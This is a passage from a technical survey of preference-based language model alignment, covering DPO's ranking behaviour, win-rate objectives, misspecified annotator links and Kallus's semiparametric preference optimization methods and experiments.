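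To see how rankings change during training, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. When the validation loss was lowest in the Pythia run they describe in detail, DPO had corrected less than 10% of the initially misranked training pairs. It had mostly widened the margins on pairs the reference policy already ranked correctly.

They attribute this to the reference policy. Let c be its log-odds against the preferred response. The trained policy ranks the pair correctly when its log-ratio difference ρ is at least c, which means that the DPO loss on the pair is at most −log σ(βc). For β = 0.1, this gives the following thresholds.

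| Reference log-odds against the preferred response | Loss needed to correct the ranking | Majority needed at the DPO optimum | Gradient weight at the point of correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 50.0% | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.313 | 73.1% | 0.269 |
| 30 | 0.049 | 95.3% | 0.047 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 99.3% | 0.007 |

The last column shows a practical obstacle that Yang and colleagues also describe. The weight on a pair starts at 0.5 and falls as ρ grows, so the gradient for a badly misranked pair becomes weak long before the ranking changes.

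The third column suggests that the DPO optimum itself may account for some of the low accuracies. If the reference log-odds against a response are 10 and 70% of annotators prefer it, the optimum leaves the pair misranked. A small difference in length can produce log-odds this large. If the reference policy gives each token a probability of about one half, a response 15 tokens longer than another starts with log-odds of 10.4 against it. Most HH-RLHF pairs have a single rater, so we don't know how many of the uncorrected pairs DPO should have corrected.

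Low ranking accuracy is therefore not evidence of a wrong link or failed calibration, since calibration concerns the sign of ρ. It also doesn't necessarily mean that the text is bad. A good answer may have a low probability because the model could phrase it in many ways. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality.

Later work has tried to raise ranking accuracy. *AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025) rewrites DPO as a loss with a margin set by the reference policy. The margin is negative on pairs the reference policy misranks, so updates shrink before the ranking is right. It is positive on pairs the reference policy ranks correctly, so updates there stay large for longer than necessary. The proposed method drops the reference policy, divides log-probabilities by length, and uses a large margin on misranked pairs and none on correctly ranked ones. The paper reports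 better ranking accuracy and better performance on other tasks. With noisy labels, however, the annotator was in the minority on some of the misranked pairs, and a larger margin on those pairs pushes the policy harder in the wrong direction.

The results are more favorable in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026), where all the ranking-based methods tested raised the correlation between the model's order of responses and the target order, compared with the model before alignment. But better ranking didn't guarantee better text. PL-DPO, one of the methods tested, won 68.9% of AlpacaEval comparisons against the 3-billion-parameter Llama base model but only 48.6% against the 8-billion-parameter one.

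### When training raises the preferred response

The second case, where both responses lose probability, led Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, to ask what learning from one more comparison guarantees. Start from a local minimum of the loss and add a comparison in which y beats y', with a small weight ε. Let s be the current score difference, g its gradient with respect to the model's parameters, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. For the logistic loss, the score difference changes by approximately

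ε · σ(−s) · gᵀH⁻¹g.

If H is positive definite and g isn't zero, every factor is positive, so y gains on y'. Bareilles and colleagues call this local pairwise monotonicity and prove it for DPO and a broad class of related losses. The proof doesn't cover SLiC, whose loss has a corner, or IPO, which pulls the difference towards a fixed target and so may shrink it when it exceeds that target. If the scores are linear in the parameters, the loss is convex and the penalty is strongly convex, the result holds for any number of new comparisons, not only for tiny additions.

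The guarantee is modest, because a score difference that rises only from −2 to −1.9 satisfies it even though the sign is still wrong. It also requires a strict local minimum, whereas large networks often have directions in which the loss is flat.

The score of y itself rises only under stronger conditions. After a small gradient step on one comparison, its change is proportional to

∇s(y) · (∇s(y) − ∇s(y')).

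This is positive when the squared length of ∇s(y) exceeds its inner product with ∇s(y'). The condition can fail when the two gradients are similar and ∇s(y') is larger. The probability of y rises if y gains on every other response, not just y'. Bareilles and colleagues study generalized Bradley–Terry losses, under which models with a separate score for each response achieve this. They consider it unlikely for language models. In their experiments with six Llama models on UltraFeedback, the score of the chosen response rose on some steps and fell on others.

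A model with three one-token responses shows how this happens. It computes each token's logit as the inner product of a hidden embedding h with a fixed vector for that token, which is (1, 1) for No, (1, 2) for Never and (−1, −1) for Yes. The embedding h starts at (0, 0), so each token has a probability of one third. Training the model to prefer No to Never moves h in the direction (1, 1) − (1, 2) = (0, −1). After a step of length 1, the logits are −1 for No, −2 for Never and 1 for Yes. No is now more likely than Never, but its probability has fallen to 11%, while that of Yes has risen to 84%.

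In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) observed the same pattern in real models. They used DPO to train OLMo-1B, on one prompt at a time, to prefer "No" to "Never". Averaged over ten prompts, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. The effect can also be harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained notably were other spellings of "Yes".

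Razin and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preference pairs meant to teach it to refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on a safety benchmark dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. To find the pairs responsible, they sum the hidden embeddings of each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared norm of the preferred response's sum. This score has the same form as the condition of Bareilles and colleagues, with embeddings in place of gradients. Removing the pairs with high scores prevented the drop in refusals.

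A different link would not have helped, because the problem comes from responses sharing the model's parameters. Razin and colleagues found similar drops with IPO.

### Win rate

A developer usually cares about the text that the policy generates. The common measure is the win rate, the probability that annotators prefer a response from the policy to one from a fixed opponent. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that no other evaluation follows from preference data alone. They require a measure to increase with the preference probability η when each side has only one response, and to weight prompts and responses by how often they occur. Only averages of h(η), where h is an increasing function, satisfy both conditions. The ordinary win rate is the case h(η) = η.

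They then distinguish two properties of a training objective:

- Win-rate correspondence: any improvement in the objective improves the win rate.
- Win-rate consistency: the optimum of the objective has the highest possible win rate.

DPO lacks the first property. In the earlier example, suppose y beats y' in 70% of comparisons and both beat z in 90%. A policy that gives y, y' and z probabilities of 42%, 18% and 40% has a win rate of 51.4% against the reference policy. A policy with 14%, 6% and 80% has the same DPO loss on the y–y' comparisons, but its win rate is 34.5%. A third policy, with 41%, 19% and 40%, has a slightly higher loss than the second because it multiplies the odds of y against y' by only 2.16, but its win rate is 51.3%.

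Zhang and Ranganath show that drawing fresh responses from the current policy doesn't fully solve this. The loss on a pair still measures how well the policy predicts the preference, not how often the policy's response wins.

DPO has a regularized form of the second property. When DPO and KL-regularized training have the same optimum, that optimum has the highest average log-odds of winning among policies no further from the reference policy than it is. Before training reaches that optimum, a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean better text, so Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing checkpoints by win rate instead of loss.

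Chen and colleagues saw a related divergence when they trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO. Early in training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As the weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

### The sizes of score gaps

A wrong link can distort the policy even when the loss is minimized exactly and every response is in the right order, because the KL-regularized policy depends on the sizes of the score gaps.

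In a simple example, three responses, A, B and C, have equal reference probabilities and qualities of 2, 1 and 0. At β = 1, the right policy gives them probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Annotators compare A with C and B with C, but never A with B. The logistic loss then fits both comparisons exactly, so each score is the log-odds of beating C, and C's score is zero.

Under a probit link, A beats C in 97.7% of comparisons and B beats C in 84.1%. The scores for A, B and C are 3.760, 1.668 and 0. At β = 1, these scores give A a probability of 0.872, but a developer can correct the overall scale by tuning β. At β = 2.0, A has the right probability and the other two have little error.

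A more irregular link does more damage. Suppose annotators add 1.5 to the quality of whichever response they see first, and the developer randomizes the order of presentation. If annotators otherwise follow a steep logistic curve, a quality difference of u gives the preference probability

F(u) = 0.5σ(4(u − 1.5)) + 0.5σ(4(u + 1.5)).

This is a legitimate common link, increasing and symmetric, but it is nearly flat for small differences because the order of presentation determines most of those comparisons. B beats C in only 56.0% of comparisons, while A beats C in 94.0%. The scores for A, B and C are 2.759, 0.239 and 0, so most of the gap between B and C disappears.

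| Annotators' link | Scores of A, B and C | β | Probabilities of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (right policy) | 2, 1, 0 | 1.00 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
| Probit | 3.760, 1.668, 0 | 2.00 | 0.665, 0.234, 0.101 |
| Order of presentation matters | 2.759, 0.239, 0 | 1.91 | 0.665, 0.178, 0.157 |

The order is right in every row, but in the last row the policy produces the worst response 74% more often than it should. Changing β can't fix this, because β scales both gaps by the same factor. DPO doesn't help either, because it reaches the same policies without a reward model. A method that recovers the gaps up to a common scale would be enough.

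The effect on average quality is smaller. At the same KL divergence from the reference policy, the right scores would give an average quality of 1.537, compared with 1.508 in the last row. Since the reference policy averages 1, the wrong link loses about 5% of the possible improvement. The wrong link matters more if C is harmful, because it raises C's probability from 0.103 to 0.157.

The choice of pairs also matters. If annotators compared all three pairs equally often, the two neighboring score gaps would be equal under any common link because the qualities are evenly spaced, and tuning β would give exactly the right policy. This fails for qualities such as 3, 1 and 0.

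The same distortion affects how a policy changes across prompts. Suppose two prompts each have two responses that are equally likely before training, with a quality gap of 1 on the first prompt and 2 on the second. At β = 1, the right policy gives the better response a probability of 73% on the first prompt and 88% on the second. With presentation effects and β = 1.91, the probabilities are 53% and 81%, so training barely changes the policy on the first prompt.

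These policies are wrong only if quality is a quantity whose average the developer wants to maximize. In the three-response example, each score is the log-odds of beating C. The policy in the last row is therefore the best one for Zhang and Ranganath's measure with h equal to the log-odds and C as the opponent, at the same β. They also trained Pythia 2.8B to maximize different versions of the win rate, varying β and how they estimated preferences, and their results suggest that the choice of h doesn't always matter.

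| Function h | Best win rate on HH-RLHF | Best win rate on OpenAssistant |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of η | 67.0% | 63.1% |
| Log-odds of η | 70.5% | 66.7% |
| η itself | 69.9% | 66.7% |

No choice of h was consistently better across settings, and the training loss a run reached predicted its win rate better than h did. This evidence comes from one small model, but it suggests that optimization failures can matter more than moderate distortions in the gaps.

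A policy can also move too far when the assumed link is right. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, consider reference policies that already match human preferences on some prompts. If 70% of annotators prefer y to y' and the reference policy produces them 70% and 30% of the time, DPO with β = 1 raises the probability of y to 84.5%. They prove that, under mild assumptions, losses in DPO's family can't improve the policy on prompts where the reference policy is poor without also moving it away from the ideal on prompts where the reference policy is already good. Whether this is harmful depends on whether the developer wants varied responses or only the best one.

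### Uses that need only the order

The distortions disappear if the developer uses scores only to compare responses, as in Sun and colleagues' example of sampling several responses and keeping the one with the highest score.

In the three-response example, choosing the best of three independent samples gives A with probability 1 − (2/3)³ = 0.704, B with probability 0.259 and C with probability 0.037. These figures are the same for all three sets of scores in the earlier table. The developer controls how far the output moves from the reference policy by choosing the number of samples, so there is no β to tune.

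The order also suffices when the KL penalty vanishes. Hu and colleagues show that as β approaches zero, DPO's optimal policy puts all its probability on the best response, if every preference probability is strictly between 0 and 1. Zhang and Ranganath prove that if Bradley–Terry holds and there is no penalty, the same policy maximizes every version of the win rate against every opponent. Their result extends to any common link, because the best response then beats each opponent at least as often as any other response.

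Choosing the best of several samples still requires the right order among all the responses the model might generate, including pairs that annotators never compared, such as A and B in the earlier chain of four responses.

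## Learning a policy without fixing the link

The right policy depends on the sizes of quality gaps, which a fixed loss generally recovers only if its implied link is the true one. Mohri and Zhong prove, for a family of regularizers, that minimizing a surrogate loss over policies is equivalent to solving the regularized reward problem if annotators follow the link that the surrogate implies.

In work first posted in December 2025, Kallus drops this condition and treats the link as an unknown increasing function. He shows that, under certain assumptions, comparisons still determine the right policy. He calls the approach Semiparametric Preference Optimization (SPO) because the policy class restricts the scores while the link can have any increasing shape.

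### From the optimal policy to a single index

The target is the policy π\* with the highest average quality among those whose average KL divergence from the reference policy is at most a budget κ. Kallus also allows other divergences. If the budget is too small for the policy to always choose the best response, π\* is the KL-regularized policy from earlier sections, with some temperature β\*. The algebra behind DPO then gives

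r(x, y) − r(x, y') = β\* t\*(x, y, y'),

where t\* is the difference between the log-ratios log(π\*/π_ref) of the two responses. If annotators follow an unknown link F, the preference probability is

η(x, y, y') = F(β\* t\*(x, y, y')) = Ψ(t\*(x, y, y')).

Statisticians call this a single-index model. Preferences depend on the prompt and the two responses only through one number, the index t\*, and the link Ψ can be any increasing function.

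The temperature has disappeared into Ψ. Suppose a quality gap of 1 gives a 73.1% majority under a logistic link. If β\* = 2, the index for this pair is 0.5 and Ψ(u) = σ(2u). If β\* = 1, the index is 1 and Ψ(u) = σ(u). Comparisons can't distinguish the two cases, but the learner doesn't need to, because the budget κ fixes the scale. After training a policy π_θ, the developer chooses β so that the policy

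π_β(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 − 1/β) · π_θ(y|x)^(1/β)

has the required divergence. Choosing β requires only prompts, not preference labels, and with m held-out prompts the resulting policy error shrinks at a rate of about 1/√m.

The remaining assumption is realizability, which means that the model class contains π\*. Each policy in the class has an index t_θ, so one of these indices is the true one. Kallus proves that if the scores behind t_θ are close to the true ones, up to a positive scale and a constant for each prompt, then the calibrated policy is close to π\*. The proof gives no numerical constant, so it shows how the error shrinks but not how large it is.

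Econometricians have studied single-index models since the 1980s, mostly to estimate the parameters of a utility function. They therefore assume that different parameters give different predictions. A neural network violates this assumption, since many settings of its weights produce the same outputs. Kallus avoids the problem by measuring error in the policy instead of the parameters.

### Why shared responses fix the gaps

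Under a common link, a larger majority means a larger gap, so we can order the gaps by their majorities. We can find their relative sizes from comparisons that share responses. Suppose A beats B in 70% of comparisons and B beats C in 70%. The two gaps are equal under any strictly increasing link, so the gap between A and C is twice as large as either. If A beats C in 80% of comparisons, then any pair with an 80% majority, on any prompt, has twice the gap of a pair with a 70% majority.

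For the general argument, suppose that some policy in the class has an index t that explains the preferences as well as t\* does, through a different link. Then t\* = m(t) for some function m that never decreases. Let u be the index t for responses 1 and 2, and v the index for responses 2 and 3. Both t and t\* are differences of scores, so on responses 1 and 3 each equals the sum of its values on the other two pairs. Hence

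m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v).

This is Cauchy's functional equation, which implies that m(qu) = q m(u) for every fraction q. Since m never decreases, the same holds for every real multiple, so m(u) = au for some a ≥ 0. Every index that explains the preferences is therefore proportional to the true one, and calibrating it to the budget gives the same policy.

The argument needs a wider variety of gaps than three responses can provide. Qualities of 3, 1 and 0 put the three gaps in the same order as qualities of 4, 1 and 0, so suitable links can produce the same majorities from both. Kallus therefore assumes that the compared triples include every gap within the model's range, paired with every sufficiently small second gap. He also assumes a finite set of responses, so the prompts must supply this variety, and the result relies on annotators using the same link for every prompt. There are only countably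 many texts, so language data can satisfy this coverage condition only approximately.

Comparisons must also cover every pair that the reference policy can produce, which excludes the earlier chain of four responses. Drawing both responses independently from the reference policy meets this requirement. If the developer samples pairs differently but still covers them all, reweighting the comparisons can correct for the difference.

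### Fitting the link along with the policy

The most direct method, Profiled SPO (PSPO), estimates the link and the policy together. Let z be 1 if the annotator chose the first response and 0 otherwise. PSPO chooses the policy that maximizes

max over increasing Ψ of the average of [z log Ψ(t_θ) + (1 − z) log(1 − Ψ(t_θ))].

DPO maximizes the same likelihood with Ψ fixed as the logistic function. Cosslett proposed the version with a free link in *Distribution-Free Maximum Likelihood Estimator of the Binary Choice Model* (1983).

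For a given policy, isotonic regression finds the best Ψ. Suppose five comparisons, in increasing order of their index, have outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm takes these outcomes as its first estimates of Ψ and averages neighbors wherever an estimate exceeds the next one. Here it averages the second and third, which gives 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.

The policy affects the fitted probabilities only through how it orders the comparisons. Like misranking risk, the objective is therefore flat almost everywhere and jumps when two comparisons swap places. In practice, Kallus fits Ψ, holds it fixed for some gradient steps on the policy, and then fits it again.

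He proves that PSPO finds the right policy as the data grow, but gives no rate of convergence. The theorem assumes limits on how flexible the class of indices can be and how rough an index can become as it shrinks toward zero. It also assumes that each index has a continuous distribution, which again is only approximately true for text.

### Plugging in a one-dimensional regression

Orthogonalized SPO (OSPO) replaces the best increasing link with a simpler function, g_θ(u), which is the probability that the first response wins given that the policy's index t_θ equals u. This function equals the true link Ψ at the right policy, but it may not be increasing for other policies. OSPO estimates g_θ from the data, substitutes the estimate for Ψ in the likelihood, and chooses the policy with the highest likelihood. Klein and Spady introduced this method in *An Efficient Semiparametric Estimator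 for Binary Response Models* (1993).

The estimate can come from kernel regression, which predicts a comparison's outcome by taking a weighted average of outcomes at similar values of the index. Kallus recommends leaving out the comparison whose probability the regression is predicting. For training in batches, he suggests using a store of recent comparisons 20 to 50 times as large as a batch.

Errors in this regression have little effect on the policy. Suppose the true probability at some index value is 0.7 and the regression gives 0.8. The expected log-likelihood falls by the KL divergence between the two, which is 0.028. With an estimate of 0.71, it falls by 0.00024, so an error one-tenth as large reduces it by less than one-hundredth as much. Small errors have no first-order effect on the expected log-likelihood because the true conditional probability maximizes it.

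The policy's error is also quadratic in the regression error, but proving this takes a further step. Let e be the typical regression error and d the distance between a candidate index and the true one, up to scale. With the exact g_θ, the candidate's expected log-likelihood is below the best by at least λd², for some constant λ. Kallus assumes that the regression makes similar errors for similar indices, so that the errors at the two indices differ by at most about e·d. Their effects on the log-likelihood then mostly cancel when OSPO compares the two policies, leaving a difference of about e²d. The candidate can look better than the true index only if λd² is below a multiple of e²d, so d is at most a multiple of e².

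Under mild conditions, kernel regression on m comparisons has an error of about m^(−1/3), up to logarithmic factors, so it contributes about m^(−2/3) to the policy error. With a million comparisons and constants ignored, this contribution is 0.0001, while the ordinary sampling error of 1/√n is 0.001. To first order, OSPO therefore performs as though the developer knew the link. It should be about as accurate as DPO in large samples if the link is logistic, and it still converges to the right policy if the link is something else.

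OSPO needs stronger identification assumptions than PSPO. Kallus assumes that if any function of t_θ predicts t\* well, then a linear function of t_θ predicts it nearly as well. He also has to determine the sign of the index separately, because reversing t_θ doesn't change how much information it carries about the outcome. A policy that inverts every preference therefore has the same likelihood under OSPO as the correct one. After training, the developer checks whether t_θ is positively correlated with the observed choices and reverses it if not. A mistake in this step would make the policy favor the worst responses, but under a smoothness condition the probability of a mistake falls exponentially with the number of comparisons.

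### Ranking pairs of comparisons

Ranking SPO (RSPO) maximizes the area under the curve (AUC) and doesn't estimate the link. The AUC is a standard measure of how well a score separates two classes. Here it is the probability that the index is higher for a random comparison that the first response won than for a random comparison that it lost, with ties counted as half.

If the order of presentation has no effect, the AUC has a simpler form. Let sᵢ be the predicted lead of the chosen response over the rejected one in comparison i. The AUC is then the probability that

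sᵢ + sⱼ > 0

for two random comparisons, again with ties counted as half. Misranking risk instead checks each lead separately. With leads of 2 and −1, one comparison has the wrong sign, but the two together count as correct for the AUC.

The AUC is highest when the index orders comparisons by their preference probabilities, so it depends on the relative sizes of majorities as well as their directions. An index that orders all comparisons correctly is an increasing transformation of the true index and, by the Cauchy argument, must be a multiple of it. Han proposed estimating choice models through such rankings in 1987, and Sherman proved in 1993 that for linear indices the error shrinks as 1/√n. These estimates generally vary more than Klein and Spady's.

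Kallus extends both OSPO and RSPO to flexible classes of indices. He measures flexibility with an exponent p, which is larger when the number of distinguishable indices grows faster with precision. In the simplest case, p = 0, both methods have a rate of about 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. At p = 2, his bound is about n^(−1/4) for OSPO and n^(−1/12) for RSPO, so halving it would require 16 times as much data for OSPO and 4,096 times as much for RSPO. These are upper bounds, so RSPO may do better in practice.

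| Method | Treatment of the link | Source in econometrics | Rate in the simplest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSPO | Fits an increasing function for each policy | Cosslett | Converges, no rate |
| OSPO | Regresses outcomes on the index | Klein and Spady | About 1/√n |
| RSPO | Uses only the order of comparisons | Han, Sherman | About 1/√n |

### The logistic surrogate in RSPO

The AUC counts signs, so it has the same flat stretches and jumps as misranking risk. Kallus replaces the count with the logistic loss and calls the result pairs-of-pairs DPO (PoP-DPO). It minimizes the average of

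log(1 + e^(−(sᵢ + sⱼ)))

over all pairs of comparisons in a batch. A developer who already uses DPO needs to change little, since the leads sᵢ are the differences of log-ratios in the DPO loss.

Replacing the count with a surrogate again raises the question of calibration, this time for the AUC. *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses* (Agarwal, 2014) proves that if the excess logistic risk over all scores goes to zero, so does the excess AUC error. The theorem covers losses on single examples, so it applies to the ordinary DPO loss with an unrestricted predictor. For losses on pairs of examples, Gao and Zhou (2015) prove that the logistic loss is consistent and show that the hinge loss can be inconsistent.

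The resulting guarantee for the policy is weak. The excess AUC error is at most a constant multiple of the square root of the excess surrogate risk, and the policy error is at most a constant multiple of the square root of the excess AUC error. The policy error is therefore at most a constant multiple of the fourth root of the excess surrogate risk, so halving the bound requires reducing that risk by a factor of 16.

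A more serious problem is that these theorems assume unrestricted scores. Take two comparisons with indices t and t' and preference probabilities η and η'. The logistic loss is lowest when

t + t' = log(η/(1 − η)) + log(η'/(1 − η')) and t − t' = log(η/(1 − η)) − log(η'/(1 − η')).

Both equations hold if the index equals the log-odds on every pair, so PoP-DPO has the same unrestricted minimizer as DPO. A policy can generally match these log-odds on every pair only under a logistic link. Under other links, fitting some pairs more closely generally means fitting others less closely.

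The compromise can put comparisons in the wrong order. For example, under the earlier link, annotators add 1.5 to the quality of the response they see first. One prompt has responses with qualities 2, 1 and 0, a second has two responses whose qualities differ by 1.7, and all four pairs are equally common.

| Pair | True gap | Preference probability | DPO score difference | PoP-DPO score difference |
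|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt, neighbors | 1.0 | 0.560 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| First prompt, best over worst | 2.0 | 0.940 | 1.51 | 1.56 |
| Second prompt | 1.7 | 0.845 | 1.70 | 1.70 |

Both losses order the responses correctly within each prompt, but they assign a larger score difference to the gap of 1.7 than to the gap of 2. The true qualities would give a higher AUC. PoP-DPO reduces the discrepancy from 0.19 to 0.14. RSPO's convergence theorem applies to the exact AUC, not to this logistic version.

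### Links that vary from pair to pair

All three learners assume that every pair shares one link. Manski's 1975 maximum score estimator needs only the weaker assumption that the better response in each pair is preferred more than half the time. It chooses the index whose sign agrees with the most observed choices, which is equivalent to minimizing misranking risk on the data. DPO replaces that count with the logistic loss, so it is a surrogate for maximum score, just as PoP-DPO is for the AUC.

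Under Manski's assumption, the data identify signs but not relative gap sizes, so they can't determine the KL-regularized policy.

Maximizing the AUC can even give the wrong signs in this setting. In the earlier example with three equally common pairs, A beats both B and C in 55% of comparisons and B beats C in 95%. The order A, B, C has the lowest misranking risk, and maximum score finds it. The highest AUC with that order is 0.683, but ranking B above A raises it to 0.761, because A's score lead over C is then smaller than B's. PSPO also ranks B above A, because learning the link helps only if the pairs share one.

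Maximum score also converges slowly. Kim and Pollard proved in *Cube Root Asymptotics* (1990) that for linear indices its error shrinks only as n^(−1/3). A rough calculation shows why. If the estimated index is off by a small amount δ, it has the wrong sign only on pairs with gaps of about δ or less, which are about a fraction δ of the comparisons. The majorities on these pairs are within about δ of 50%, so the misranking risk rises by only about δ². Only these pairs contribute noise to the observed difference in risk, so that noise is about √(δ/n). The error is therefore detectable only when δ² exceeds √(δ/n), that is, when δ exceeds n^(−1/3).

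The AUC avoids this by comparing each index value with many others, not only with zero. Each comparison's contribution then changes gradually with δ, the noise is about δ/√n, and errors become detectable once their size is about n^(−1/2). So halving the error takes about four times as much data with the AUC and eight times as much with maximum score.

### Experiments with a changing link

Kallus tested the methods by simulating annotators with the link

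F(u) = 0.5σ(4(u − s)) + 0.5σ(4(u + s)),

where a larger shift s moves the link further from the logistic. At s = 0 it is exactly logistic, and at s = 1.5 it is the link with presentation effects in the table above.

In the synthetic experiment, each prompt was a list of 20 normally distributed numbers with 10 possible responses. The reference policy was uniform. The teacher was a randomly chosen neural network with two hidden layers, and quality was 10 times the log-ratio of the teacher to the reference policy. The learners used the same architecture as the teacher, which guaranteed realizability. Each method trained on 1,000 comparisons, and Kallus repeated the experiment 1,000 times for shifts from 0 to 1.5. He then compared average quality at a KL divergence of 0.2.

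With a logistic link, all the methods did well. As the shift grew, DPO got worse. RSPO, in its PoP-DPO form, held up somewhat better at small shifts but also got worse, which Kallus attributes to its logistic surrogate. PSPO did less well overall, but its performance stayed roughly the same across shifts. OSPO did best at every shift. Even the methods that learn the link did slightly worse at large shifts, because the link is then nearly flat around zero, so close comparisons carry little information.

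OSPO led even at s = 0, which is surprising because the theory predicts only that it should match DPO there in large samples. The size of the log-ratios may explain this. Quality is 10 times the teacher's log-ratio and the link is four times as steep as the standard logistic, so DPO has to learn log-ratios 40 times as large as the teacher's, while OSPO only has to learn them up to a scale factor.

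The second experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. Kallus first fine-tuned it lightly on 2,000 examples from UltraFeedback to produce the reference policy. For each of 5,000 UltraFeedback prompts, he sampled two responses of up to 128 tokens and scored them with Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with 1.7 billion parameters whose scores stood in for true quality. He rescaled the score differences to a standard deviation of 1 and simulated preferences from them. He then used each method to train a small adapter on the preferences alone.

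At a KL divergence of 0.5, the methods performed similarly with a logistic link. DPO did worse as the shift grew, while the other three were fairly robust. PSPO and OSPO were noisier and possibly unstable, so Kallus considers PoP-DPO the most practical choice. He ran only four replications, describes both experiments as proofs of concept, and says the main contribution is theoretical.

The details of training and evaluation weaken this evidence further. Each run had 100 steps of four comparisons each and 25 parameter updates in total, so the gradient steps used at most 400 of the 5,000 comparisons. With four comparisons in a batch, PoP-DPO had only six distinct pairs of comparisons at each step. To stabilize PSPO and OSPO, Kallus mixed a 5% logistic component into their estimated links. He measured quality on only 64 prompts, drawn from the same 5,000 as the training data, and the method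 for generating text at a chosen β was approximate.

The link was also closer to logistic than in the synthetic experiment, because Kallus removed the factor of 4 after rescaling the gaps. The table compares the two links at a shift of 1.5, the largest used in the synthetic experiment.

| Gap | Synthetic link | Language-model link | Rescaled logistic, σ(0.65u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.560 | 0.651 | 0.657 |
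| 2 | 0.940 | 0.797 | 0.786 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.903 | 0.875 |

A change of units brings the logistic curve within three percentage points of the language-model link at these gaps. No change of units brings it close to the synthetic link, whose log-odds grow more than elevenfold when the gap doubles from 1 to 2. This may explain why PoP-DPO held up in the second experiment but not in the first. It also makes it less clear that the wrong link caused DPO's decline in the second. Kallus ran both experiments, and nobody else seems to have replicated them yet.

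### Limited policy classes and other methods

The convergence theorems don't apply if the policy class is too small to contain π\*. The preferences still follow a single-index model, but the true index is no longer among the candidates. Each of the three learners then finds the best candidate by its own objective, and their choices may differ. An index can fit the preferences well and still give a poor policy. Kallus expects a bound that adds an approximation error to the sampling error, but proving one would require further assumptions.

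Leaving the link unspecified doesn't prevent the reversal that Gopalan and colleagues found in their one-parameter policy class. With their uneven comparisons of A, B and C, the expected AUC is 0.61 when B ranks first and 0.39 when A does. An exact version of RSPO would therefore also choose B, although A is the best response.

Zhang and Ying (2025) propose an algorithm that changes the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction, collects a batch of comparisons between outputs of the old and new policies, and uses the results to decide which way to move. It needs only the sign of the difference in value, so it doesn't have to know the link to convert win rates into quality gaps. *Sign-SZPO* develops the method for reinforcement learning from preferences in general, including tasks with many successive actions. The method needs new comparisons for each update, whereas Kallus's learners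 can use an existing dataset.

Two other methods drop the common link. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) combines a model of pairwise preferences with an estimate of the reference policy, and is consistent if either one is correct. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) treats training as a game between two policies, so it also works for cyclic preferences. Without regularization, it targets a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. This policy may differ from the one with the highest average quality.
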